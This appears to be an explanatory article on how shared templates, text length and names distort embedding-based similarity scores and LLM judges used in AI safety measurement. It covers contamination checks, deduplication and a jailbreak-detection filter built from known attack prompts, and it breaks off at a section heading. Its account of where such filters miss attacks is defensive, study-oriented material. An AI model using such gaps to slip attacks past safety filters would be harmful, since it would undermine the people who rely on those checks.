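# How shared surface features mislead similarity judgments in AI safety measurement

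## What does a similarity judgment measure, and what can mislead it?

A similarity judgment is a decision about whether, or how closely, two items are alike. Researchers who test the safety of large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, rely on many such judgments. They need to know whether a test question already appeared in a model's training data, whether two test items are effectively duplicates, whether an incoming prompt resembles a known attack, and which of two answers is safer. Nobody can read millions of pairs, so software makes most of these decisions, either by comparing numerical representations of the texts or by giving the texts to a second language model to judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and found a common problem in which the proxy researchers compute can improve while the property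 it stands for remains uncertain.

Consider three harmless requests to a chatbot.

- The cat email: "Write a short, polite email to my landlord asking whether I may keep a cat."
- The lease email: "Write a short, polite email to my landlord asking for a copy of the lease."
- The flat-owner question: "How should I put it to the owner of my flat that I'd like a cat?"

The cat email opens the same way as the lease email but has a different aim. It shares its aim with the flat-owner question, though the two have hardly a phrase in common. Most people asked which two senders want the same thing would immediately pick the cat email and the flat-owner question, but software may not.

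### Embeddings, thresholds and nearest neighbours

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a trained model, the encoder, represents a text or image, so that a computer can compare items by calculation. Early encoders gave each word one fixed list; sentence encoders give one list to a whole sentence or passage. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, for which *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard formula:

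cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom line treats each list as an arrow and divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only direction counts. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no overlap.

Suppose an encoder used just three numbers, standing roughly for "polite email to a landlord", "cats" and "leases". It might give the cat email (3, 1, 0), the lease email (3, 0, 1) and the flat-owner question (1, 2, 0). The two emails have a cosine of 9/10, or 0.90, while the cat email and the flat-owner question have a cosine of 5/√50, or about 0.71. A pair counts as alike if its score is above a chosen threshold. At 0.80, the two emails match and the two cat requests do not, and both results are wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.95 fixes only the first mistake, and lowering it to 0.70 fixes only the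 second. No threshold fixes both, because the scores rank the pairs in the wrong order.

Those vectors are invented. Real encoders use hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with such a clear meaning, but their scores can look similar. In Hugging Face's guide *Sentence Similarity*, "That is a happy person" scores 0.853 against "That is a happy dog". With a different encoder, "I'm very happy" scores 0.894 against "I'm happy" but only 0.605 against "I'm filled with happiness". The 0.853 and the 0.605 shouldn't be compared, because each encoder has its own scale. For example, the first encoder gives 0.655 to "That is a happy person" and "Today is a sunny day", which have little to do with each other, while the encoder in Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity* gives 0.666 to "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!", which are close to paraphrases.

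The threshold depends on the purpose as well as the encoder. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check factual claims, deleted a training claim if its cosine similarity to an earlier training claim was at least 0.70, or if its similarity to a test claim was at least 0.90.

Most applications compare one new item with a large store. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored item with the highest cosine similarity to the new one, and the system applies its threshold to that single score. For example, the filter in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) holds 13,811 known attack prompts and blocks any query whose best match reaches 0.66. Adding items to the store can raise a query's best score but never lower it, so a larger store catches more attacks and also blocks more innocent prompts.

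Embedding scores track meaning moderately well, according to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Annotators rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding scores had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the meaning ratings. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.606. One pair with a cosine of 0.852 received 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. Some surface features seem to matter little. Across 500 pairs, embedding scores were only weakly related to whether two answers both used lists (0.139), were of similar length (0.075) or both had headers (−0.020). They were much more closely related to overlap in wording (0.63 to 0.65), but answers that mean the same thing also tend to use the same words, so that figure alone doesn't show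 that wording misleads the encoder.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades, classifies or compares the outputs of other models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes two formats. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each answer separately, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same prompt and either picks the better or safer one or returns a tie.

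A judge can also return a plain yes or no. Studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse, most often report a figure based on these verdicts, called the attack success rate. It is the share of harmful requests for which a judge rules the model's reply harmful, so 30 such rulings on 100 requests make a rate of 30%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which can be thought of as an expert's ruling on whether the reply broke a stated policy. Claims about safety concern the criterion, but the published rate comes from the judge, whose verdicts may differ from the expert's. The rate also depends on which prompts are counted. If a filter blocks some prompts and researchers compute the rate only over those that get through,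 the rate can rise while the number of successful attacks falls, which is why Alanova and colleagues prefer the absolute reduction in successful attacks.

### Four uses and what "alike" should mean in each

**Contamination detection** means checking whether a model was trained on the questions of a test it later took. Word-for-word copies are easy to find. Semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test item in different words, are harder. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) in practice counts a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Learning to solve a general problem can be enough to solve a special case of it, but the reverse need not hold. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully express this relation. Spiesberger and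 colleagues use it only to retrieve candidates, then have an LLM judge classify a sample of them.

**Deduplication** removes repeats from a collection. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings to find items in web-scale training data that were similar in meaning but not identical, and pruning these semantic duplicates sped up learning. In a safety test, the reason for pruning is statistical, so two items should count as alike when the second adds no independent evidence. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, looked for overlapping strings of characters among its 200 harm questions and found 38 redundant. Its effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same statistical precision, was therefore nearer 162. An error margin calculated for 200 independent questions would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or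 1.11.

Alanova and colleagues' filter compares new prompts with known jailbreaks. It relies on the hypothesis that prompts with malicious intent lie close together in embedding space. A new prompt should therefore count as similar to a stored attack when it serves the same kind of goal. The filter should catch a new attack in fresh wording but let through a harmless request for a role-play scene, even if that request opens with the same stock phrase as an attack.

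**Judging answers** fits the word "alike" least well, because a pairwise judge assesses which of two answers comes closer to a standard, not whether they match each other. An answer can mislead the judge by resembling its learned picture of a good or safe one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, explain how such a picture could go wrong. Language models commonly apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies and safe answers turn up together. If 80% of the safe answers in a human-labelled set contain an apology, a judge that agrees with the labels may have recognised either safety or apologies, and researchers cannot tell which from agreement alone.

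### Noise for one question, evidence for another

The flat-owner example looks easy only because the question was "who wants the same thing?" If it had been "which of these would make suitable practice for a class on formal emails?", the two emails would belong together. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that the similarity of two sentences is ill-defined until someone names the respect in which to compare them. Take a large green ball bouncing on the street and a small green avocado from a shop: alike in colour, unlike in size. They write overall similarity as a weighted sum,

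similarity = w₁ · sim₁ + w₂ · sim₂ + … (weights adding up to 1)

where each term compares one aspect and each annotator silently supplies the weights. Say the two emails score 1 for form and 0.1 for aim. Someone who puts 80% of the weight on form arrives at 0.82, and someone who puts 80% on aim arrives at 0.28. Neither has made an error. The trouble starts when a researcher has one set of weights in mind and the encoder, through its training, has another.

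A nuisance feature is a property of the inputs that changes a score but is irrelevant to what the score is meant to measure. Whether a feature is a nuisance therefore depends on what is being measured. A template, meaning fixed wording or structure that recurs across items with different specific content, is a nuisance when the score is meant to measure whether two requests are for the same thing. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, avoided deduplication by word overlap because that method may discard prompts that share a template but differ in meaning.

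A shared template is evidence when the question is whether two items came from the same source. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,756 descriptions of software tools that AI models can call. Every near-duplicate pair came from within a single server, the bundle of tools that one project offers. Tools in the same server naturally have similar names, such as those beginning with "list", "get" and "create". Across independent authors, the near-duplicate rate was 0.0% at every threshold, so shared form was a good sign of shared authorship in this sample.

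In jailbreak detection, either the goal of a prompt or its framing can be the nuisance, depending on what the detector is meant to recognise. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, model a prompt as a goal plus a framing and build pairs that hold one fixed and vary the other. Their detector looks for suspicious framing and ignores the goal. A filter meant to recognise what a sender wants would need to ignore the framing instead.

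*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance for a task more strictly, as anything that affects the data and is statistically independent of the right answer. Under this definition, an apology does not count as a nuisance for a safety judge, because apologies and safety are correlated in ordinary data. An apology still misleads the judge, because putting one in front of a harmful answer does not make the answer safe. For safety measurement, the more useful test is to change only the feature and check whether the right answer changes.

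### False matches, missed matches and tilted preferences

A judgment of "alike" or "not alike" can be wrong in two ways. A false match is a pair that is judged alike but differs in the respect that matters, such as the two emails at a threshold of 0.80. A missed match is a pair that is alike in that respect but is judged not alike, such as the two cat requests. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of negative cases (distinct pairs, harmless prompts, safe replies) that it wrongly flags, and its recall is the share of positive cases that it finds.

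Long texts with one decisive difference are prone to false matches. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two unimportant words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one sentence, so the two contradict each other, raises the similarity to 0.98.

LLM judges also make both errors, but at different rates. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It mistook at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates for duplicates. But where one programming problem covered only part of another, it missed 30.4% of the pairs from one benchmark and 16.5% from a second, so their contamination estimates are lower bounds. Which error does more harm depends on the use, since a false match can mean deleting a good test item or blocking an innocent user, while a missed match can mean counting the same evidence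 twice or letting an attack through.

Pairwise judging has an error of its own, a tilted preference. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, model the probability that a judge picks answer a over answer b as

P(a over b) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is an answer's true quality, x records a feature of its presentation (1 for elaborate, 0 for terse), c is how much the judge favours that feature, and κ is how much the judge favours whichever answer comes first. Suppose two drafts of the cat email have qualities of 2 and 1.5, the weaker one is elaborate, c is 1 and κ is 0. The judge responds to apparent quality, θ + cx, which is 2 for the better draft and 2.5 for the worse. The worse draft therefore wins about 62% of the time, compared with 38% if the judge responded only to true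 quality.

Comparisons alone, however many are collected, cannot show whether a judge prefers elaboration itself or elaborate answers are better. If c is lowered by any amount and the quality of every elaborate answer is raised by the same amount, the model predicts the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues found a strong preference for elaboration in cheap judges and none in frontier judges, so researchers have to test each judge for it.

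One way to test whether surface features mislead a judge is to hold the content fixed and vary the presentation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each answer with a copy that opened with an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. Most of their 11 judges, all models from 2024 or earlier, favoured the apologetic copy. One, Command R, penalised it, while the larger Command R Plus correctly called a tie on nearly every pair. When a judge starts from a correct verdict, the corresponding measure is the flip rate, which is the share of those verdicts that change when only a reply's presentation changes.

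## How does a shared feature raise a similarity score?

In the invented three-number encoder, the cat email and the lease email had a cosine of 0.90 although their senders wanted different things. Their embeddings, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), each have a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, and 9 of that 10 comes from the number for "polite email to a landlord", which is the same in both. The embeddings differ only in the numbers for cats and leases, which contribute the remaining tenth.

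### A model of template and content

The same reasoning works for any encoder if we split each embedding into a template part and a content part. Let α be the share of the squared length that comes from the template. Then

e = √α · t + √(1 − α) · k

where t is an arrow of length 1 for the template and k an arrow of length 1 for the content. Multiplying two such embeddings gives

cos(e, e′) = α(t · t′) + (1 − α)(k · k′) + √(α(1 − α)) · (t · k′ + k · t′)

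If template directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to content directions, the last term is zero. If the two items also have the same template, t · t′ is 1. Writing c for the similarity of their content, we get

score = α + (1 − α)c

Suppose α is 0.7 and the two emails have a content similarity of 0.4, since both ask a landlord for something. They score 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, above a cut-off of 0.80. The flat-owner question nearly paraphrases the cat email, so suppose that pair has a content similarity of 0.9. The two templates are unrelated, so the template term is zero and the pair scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

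The harm depends on whether every item in the collection has the same template. If so, the score still rises with c, so the pairs stay in the right order, but their scores fall in a narrower range. With α at 0.7, pairs with no content in common score 0.7, and a cut-off of 0.80 lets through any pair whose content similarity is above one third. A researcher who notices this can raise the cut-off. In a mixed collection, a pair that shares a template can outscore a pair that doesn't but has more similar content. This happens whenever α/(1 − α) is larger than the gap in content similarity between the two pairs. The gap here is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so any α above one third ranks the wrong pair first, and changing the cut-off can't correct the order.

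The model assumes that embeddings have length 1, that α is the same for both items, and that template and content are at right angles. The last two assumptions hold only roughly for real encoders. α is presumably larger for a long template around a short request than for a stock opening before a long request. Template wording also often carries some content. For example, "write a polite email" is part of what the sender wants.

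### The direction that all texts share

Some of the similarity between two embeddings has nothing to do with the particular pair. For most encoders, embeddings lie in a narrow cone around one common direction, a property called anisotropy, so even two unrelated sentences have a positive cosine. The average of many unrelated embeddings is therefore far from zero, whereas it would be close to zero if they pointed evenly in all directions.

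The length of the average embedding tells us how positive. Take n embeddings of length 1 with mean vector m. Their sum is n·m, so all the dot products together, including each embedding with itself, add up to n²‖m‖². The n self-products are 1 each. Removing them and dividing by the number of remaining pairs gives

mean cosine = (n²‖m‖² − n) / (n(n − 1)) ≈ ‖m‖²

For a large collection, then, the mean pairwise cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the mean vector.

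Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured the mean vector for 38 encoders, in most cases on 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. Its length ranged from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.86 for e5-small. The average cosine between two random Wikipedia sentences is the square of this length, or about 0.04 for the first encoder and 0.74 for the second. These encoders aren't typical, because the researchers deliberately included some with long mean vectors. The vector's direction depends much more on the encoder than on the language of the texts. For one multilingual encoder, the mean vector from English alone had a cosine of 0.973 with the mean vector from ten languages combined.

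Ren and colleagues tested the effect of a template on the same encoder by putting a fixed instruction to classify the text in front of every sentence. The length of the mean vector rose from 0.849 to 0.926, so the average cosine between unrelated sentences rose from about 0.72 to 0.86. A longer instruction about retrieving web passages raised the average cosine only to 0.74, so the number of shared words does not alone determine the size of the effect.

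These figures can also be used to check the α model. A rise from 0.72 to 0.86 requires an α of about 0.49 for the classification instruction. If the instruction only added an orthogonal component, the mean vectors with and without it would have a cosine of about 0.66, but Ren and colleagues measured 0.868. The instruction evidently pushes sentences partly along the direction they already shared. The model therefore predicts the sign of the effect correctly but oversimplifies the geometry.

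A common direction affects every text, as a shared template would, so by itself it narrows the range of similarity scores without changing their order. It distorts the order when some texts lie closer to the common direction than others, which can happen when texts differ in length.

### Text length mistaken for agreement

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalyzed a finding that one of them had published earlier. The original study used the mean pairwise cosine similarity of each month's comments to test whether political discussion on Reddit had become more uniform since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Among right-leaning users of r/AskConservatives, this measure had been falling, but after December 2022 it was 0.0081 above the level predicted by the earlier trend. It changed far less among left-leaning users of r/AskALiberal.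 This seemed to show that AI had made conservatives in particular sound more alike.

The embeddings came from DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model not trained to compare sentences. It produces an embedding for each word or word fragment, and the study averaged these into one embedding per comment. For the re-examination, Liu and Shu added two encoders trained for sentence similarity, BGE and mpnet. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the authors and topics were the same at every length.

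| Encoder | Mean cosine of random comments | Mean cosine of the cut comments, from 10 to 150 words | Share of mean similarity in the leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | rises from 0.904 to 0.968 | 99.9% |
| BGE | 0.520 | rises from 0.452 to 0.612 | 99.4% |
| mpnet | 0.111 | stays between 0.125 and 0.151 | 94.4% |

With DeBERTa, length alone changed the measure by 0.064, eight times the published break. The change was even larger in absolute terms with BGE, so training a model for sentence similarity doesn't guarantee that length won't affect the measure. With mpnet, the measure barely changed.

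Cutting a comment removes content as well as length. The embedding developer Jina AI thinks length raises similarity mainly because longer texts cover more things, so their embeddings spread over more of the space and overlap more with any other. In a test of its own encoder, unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.254 and unrelated documents 0.343. When the testers joined the documents in groups of ten, the average rose to 0.658. A cut-off of 0.5 that rejects most unrelated pairs of single documents would accept nearly all pairs of joined ones.

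Averaging explains much of this. Imagine an encoder that embeds a long text as the average of its k passages, and suppose any two passages, from the same text or not, have a cosine of r. Two such long texts then have a cosine of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Combining passages partly cancels out the features specific to each one and keeps the features they all share. For ten documents with an r of 0.343, the formula gives 0.84. The measured value is lower, at 0.658, but the formula correctly predicts an increase. It also fits Jina AI's remark that joining copies of the same document would not have this effect, because nothing would cancel.

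Liu and Shu then tested how much of the Reddit finding could come from comment length alone. They replaced every comment with a randomly chosen one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and all months. This placebo data kept each month's mix of comment lengths but removed any link to its original topics, authors, politics and dates. They repeated this fifty times and ran the original analysis on each version. The difference between the two political groups was 0.0089 in the real sample and averaged 0.0072 in the placebo data, or 81% of the effect. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 58% of the placebo runs.

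Length could produce a break in December 2022 even though it didn't change abruptly that month. Right-leaning comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. With DeBERTa, comments look more diverse as they get shorter. The analysis fitted a straight line to the years of decline and extended it past 2022, so the flat stretch that followed registered as a rise above the trend.

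Short comments may differ in content from long ones, so the placebo could still reflect differences in content as well as length. To rule this out, the researchers drew every month's comments from one pool of 8,000 long comments and cut them to match the observed lengths. This version reproduced 78% of the effect with DeBERTa and 96% with BGE. When they compared only comments of similar length, no encoder showed a significant difference between the groups.

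The same fault appeared on a second platform, where lengths moved in the opposite direction. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, answers grew slightly longer after ChatGPT's release, and DeBERTa similarity rose by 1.62 and 1.63 standard deviations. The length-only placebo rose by more, 1.90 and 2.09 standard deviations, so the increase in similarity is not good evidence that AI made the answers more uniform.

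### What centering removes and what it leaves

If a common direction inflates similarity scores, the obvious remedy is to remove it. The mean cosine similarity is a sum over orthogonal directions, so Liu and Shu could calculate exactly how much each direction contributes. They ranked the directions by their share of the embeddings' total squared length. The top-ranked direction accounted for 99.9% of DeBERTa's mean cosine similarity.

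That figure alone is weak evidence of a length effect, since mpnet, which barely reacts to length, has 94.4%. A high share is close to automatic, because the mean cosine is the squared length of the mean vector, and the leading direction was almost identical to the mean vector in the five encoders for which Ren and colleagues compared them. What varies along that direction is more informative. With DeBERTa, the leading direction's monthly contribution had a correlation of 0.78 with comment length, and it supplied 0.0065 of the 0.0089 difference between the groups. The next four directions supplied another 0.0022. In mpnet, the length signal was in minor directions that hardly affect the mean cosine.

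Centering means subtracting the mean vector from every embedding. Researchers usually then rescale each result to length 1 (renormalization). On the Reddit comments, this changed the shape of the text-length effect but did not remove it. DeBERTa's mean cosine was 0.337 for ten-word texts, 0.026 for forty-word texts and 0.321 for 150-word texts. The shortest comments cluster together at some distance from the overall mean, and so do the longest ones, in a different place.

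Liu and Shu also found that centering with renormalization can reverse a real effect. They re-analysed 293 short stories from a randomized experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers saw a story idea from an AI model. Those writers wrote more similar stories, and the difference appeared in raw embeddings from all three encoders, at 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centering and renormalization, the AI-assisted stories scored as less alike than the others with every encoder, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

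If two typical stories lie close to the mean, their remainders after centering might be (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which are only 0.14 apart. Two unusual stories might have remainders of (0.6, 0) and (0.5, 0.3), which are 0.32 apart. When the remainders are scaled to length 1, the typical pair has a cosine of 0 and the unusual pair has a cosine of 0.86, even though the typical pair is closer together. The AI-assisted stories were the typical ones, partly because they contributed two thirds of the pooled mean. Their short remainders were mostly noise, which scaling magnified. Squared distance to the centre of each group, which needs no scaling, recovered the original effect at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

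Removing the common direction may still help in some settings. A closely related step gave small gains on classification benchmarks in 29 of Ren and colleagues' 38 encoders. But removing the common direction takes out only what all the items share, so it leaves in place a template that is shared within some pairs but not others.

### Same wording, different physics

In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) wrote five correct answers to the question of how much work is done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. The answers expressed the same relationship in different words. They then made three flawed copies of each answer, changing as little as possible. In one copy they used temperatures in degrees Celsius instead of absolute temperatures, in another they turned the temperature ratio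 upside down, and in the third they confused the work with the heat that the engine gives off.

The twenty statements consisted of five correct physics answers and three flawed copies of each. Sorting them by physics would put the correct answers together and each kind of mistake in its own group. Sorting by wording would put each correct answer with its flawed copies. The researchers embedded the statements with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and drew a map in which similar statements attract each other. The statements clustered by wording. The clusters were somewhat blurred with ordinary cosine similarity and sharper after centering, because centering removed what all twenty statements shared and the most prominent thing left was how each was phrased.

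This is a small demonstration with one encoder, and the researchers judged the clusters by eye. It is also a hard test, because a flawed copy shares most of its meaning with the original as well as most of its words. Placing the two together is therefore partly right, but the detail that decides whether the answer is correct makes up only a tiny share of the embedding. In the α model, everything irrelevant to the grade is part of the template.

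The researchers' main study, on real exam answers, supports the same conclusion. They compared 992 handwritten solutions from a thermodynamics exam, transcribed by a language model, to test whether solutions with similar embeddings received similar marks. Across nine ways of computing embeddings and five styles of transcription, the highest rank correlation was 0.198. Marks are a rough standard for likeness, since two students can earn the same mark for quite different work. Still, a similarity score this weakly related to correctness could not replace a grader.

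### Same name, different story

Shared names can also raise a similarity score. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) compared three very short stories. In the original, Alejandro examines an injured bird and gives it food. In a paraphrase, Jelani does the same. In the third story, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 19 encoders, 18 gave the original a higher similarity score with the third story than with the paraphrase. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the scores were 0.853 for the third story and 0.660 for the paraphrase. Only Google's encoder scored the paraphrase higher, at 0.864 compared with 0.848.

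The example overstates the role of names, because the paraphrase also changed other words (such as "wounded" for "injured"), while the third story kept those words. A cleaner experiment in the same study changed only the names. The researchers took film summaries averaging about 117 words and made 20 versions of each, with different names for the people and countries. If names had no effect, any two versions of a summary would have a cosine of 1. The average cosine ranged from 0.681 to 0.950, depending on the encoder.

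Those numbers aren't directly comparable, because encoders with a strong common direction give high scores to everything. After the name swap, e5-base-v2 scored 0.923 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 0.706, which makes e5-base-v2 look far more robust. But Ren and colleagues found that unrelated Wikipedia sentences average about 0.69 with e5-base-v2 and 0.04 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. As a share of the distance between "unrelated" and "identical", the name swap lowered the score by about 25% for e5-base-v2 and 30% for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The comparison is rough, since Wikipedia sentences are shorter than film summaries, but it removes most of the apparent gap in robustness.

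Manchanda and Shivaswamy acknowledge that a name can be part of a text's meaning rather than a nuisance feature. For example, replacing Albert Einstein's name in an article about him would defeat the article's purpose. But the hero's name hardly matters in an invented story, and the same is true of the names in many safety test items that differ only in whom they mention.

### Why length barely registered in another study

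This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that embedding similarity was almost unrelated to whether two chatbot answers were of similar length, used lists or had headers. Their main encoder was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but the result held with two others. With those, the correlations were −0.111 and −0.021 for length, and also close to zero for headers and lists. Whether both answers had a stock opening such as "Sure!" made no difference either.

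Liu and Shu varied the length of the texts, while Qiu and colleagues recorded how close two answers were in length. By Qiu and colleagues' measure, a pair of 20-word answers and a pair of 500-word answers are both perfect matches. If an encoder scores long texts as more similar to each other and short texts as less similar, the two pairs' scores move in opposite directions, and the correlation between length match and similarity can stay near zero. An encoder could therefore have a sizeable length effect like the Reddit one and still pass Qiu and colleagues' check.

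The encoders also differ. Random pairs of answers had an average cosine of about 0.105 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, while random pairs of Reddit comments had an average of 0.924 with DeBERTa. The Qwen figure is close to the 0.111 of mpnet, the encoder that barely responded to length on Reddit. This suggests that length has little effect on similarity when embeddings share only a weak common direction, but that is an inference from two sets of texts, and neither study included the truncation test on Qwen's encoder.

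Length can greatly affect a conclusion about a whole collection of texts while hardly affecting which of two texts is the nearer match. The disputed break on Reddit was 0.0081, which would be invisible in any one comparison, where differences in content change the score far more. Averaged over thousands of comments, those differences mostly cancel out, and the small, consistent effect of length remains.

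Under the α model, a few list or header marks, or a "Sure!" at the start, would have a tiny α because they make up very little of a long answer. Features that run through the whole text had more weight. Qiu and colleagues found correlations of 0.48 to 0.62 for similarity in the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and 0.33 to 0.37 for punctuation habits. Some of that will reflect content, as with shared wording. The subject had by far the largest effect. Answers by different chatbots to the same prompt had an average cosine of about 0.82. When two texts share a topic, most of a high score may therefore come from the topic, leaving little of the scale to separate agreement from disagreement.

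Shared formatting seems to do little harm with current encoders. Shared phrases, names and subject matter do more harm, especially in short texts that differ in one decisive detail. The effect of length depends heavily on the encoder and on whether the claim is about pairs of texts or averages. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general warning that embeddings respond to form over meaning.

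### How training can teach a shortcut

Encoders respond to such features partly because of how developers train them. The usual method is contrastive learning. The developer supplies pairs of items that belong together, called positive pairs, and treats items from different pairs as negatives. Training pulls the positives together and pushes the negatives apart. For one item, the quantity that training tries to make small is

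loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

where s⁺ is the item's cosine similarity to its partner, the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives in the same batch, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences. Nothing in the formula mentions meaning. Any feature that partners share and negatives lack will reduce the loss.

Even a weak shared feature can greatly reduce the loss. With a batch of 64 and a τ of 0.05, both common settings, an encoder that gives every pair the same score has a loss of 4.16. If some feature raises the partner's cosine just 0.1 above the negatives', the partner counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as each negative, and the loss falls to 2.25. The encoder has removed nearly half of the loss without representing what any item is about.

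*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) gave an early description of the problem for images. Its method, SimCLR, trained a network to match positive pairs, each made of two random crops of the same photograph. Pixel histograms showed that crops of one photo usually have similar colours. A network could therefore match them by colour without recognising the object, and the paper conjectured that networks do so. To prevent this, SimCLR randomly distorted the colours of each crop. Of the combinations of distortions the paper tested, cropping with colour distortion worked especially well.

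In text, the equivalent feature is length. SimCSE, an influential 2021 method, forms a positive pair by passing the same sentence through the encoder twice, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. The two copies always have the same length, while two different sentences usually don't. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *ESimCSE*, suspected that the encoder would learn to treat equal length as a sign of equal meaning. They compared SimCSE's scores with human ratings on seven sets of sentence pairs. The average difference was 18.18 for pairs within three words of each other in length and 16.34 for the rest, which they took as confirmation.

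A gap of 1.84 is modest, and pairs of similar length may differ from other pairs in other ways too. Wu and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the training. They repeated a few words at random in one copy of each sentence ("I like like this apple"), which changes the length but barely affects the meaning. This alone raised the correlation with human ratings on a development set from 82.45 to 84.09, where 100 is perfect.

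SimCSE normally cuts training sentences to 32 tokens (words or word fragments). *A Sentence is Worth 128 Pseudo Tokens* (2022) found that raising the limit to 64 or 128 markedly lowered the encoder's performance, even though it could then train on fuller sentences. The paper suggests that higher limits widened the differences in length between negatives, which made the shortcut more useful.

This shortcut concerns closeness in length, which Qiu and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to similarity in three recent encoders. The shortcut may have faded as training methods changed. Contrastive training also cannot explain the Reddit result for DeBERTa, which was not trained that way. Averaging word embeddings is the more likely cause of that result.

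The reasoning about the loss still applies to templates and names. When the negatives are sentences drawn at random from a large collection, hardly any of them share a template or names with the item being compared. Texts that do share these features are usually about the same subject, so an encoder that relies on them will nearly always be right during training. Pairs like the cat email and the lease email, which share a template but differ in purpose, are so rare in such a batch that training does little to teach the encoder to tell them apart.

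## When does contamination detection find matches that are not there?

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers therefore search their training data for test items and delete what they find. A missed match leaves an inflated score in place, while a false match makes a sound test look leaked or leads the developer to delete useful training data. Pairs like the cat email and the lease email are especially likely to produce false matches, because encoders get little training in telling them apart and a search that keeps each test item's nearest neighbours will tend to collect them.

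### Counting shared words

Most developers look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that a test item and a training text have in common, rather than comparing embeddings. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the procedures that developers disclosed for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers named worked on strings of words or characters. The n-grams ranged from 10 to 20 tokens, and 13 was the most common length. Only Google, in its report on Gemini 2.5, mentioned a check for meaning, and it gave no details.

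The n-gram length sets how many consecutive words two texts must share to count as a match. The cat email and the lease email are each fifteen words long and open with the same nine words, so a 13-gram check treats them as different. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, describe a looser rule they used for a cybersecurity model at Cisco. It looks for shared runs of eight tokens and flags a test item if more than half of its tokens match. If we count words as tokens, the two emails share 60% of their length, so this rule would treat one as a copy of the other. Neither rule matches the cat email with the flat-owner question.

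Word matching, like embedding comparison, can flag questions as copies when they only share a template. In one match the Cisco team found with word matching, a test question asks whether a certain crane could lift Mount Everest, and a training question asks about the same crane and Mount Emei. That match is arguably valid, though, because the reasoning and the answer are the same for both mountains.

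An embedding search is meant to compare text by meaning. It embeds the training data passage by passage, runs a nearest-neighbour search for each test item, and keeps either the passages above a similarity threshold or a fixed number of the nearest ones. An LLM judge then decides which of these pairs are real duplicates. Because the judge takes the most compute, it reads only the pairs the search retrieved, so it can reject false matches but can't recover duplicates the search missed.

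### What lay near the test items in Olmo 3's data

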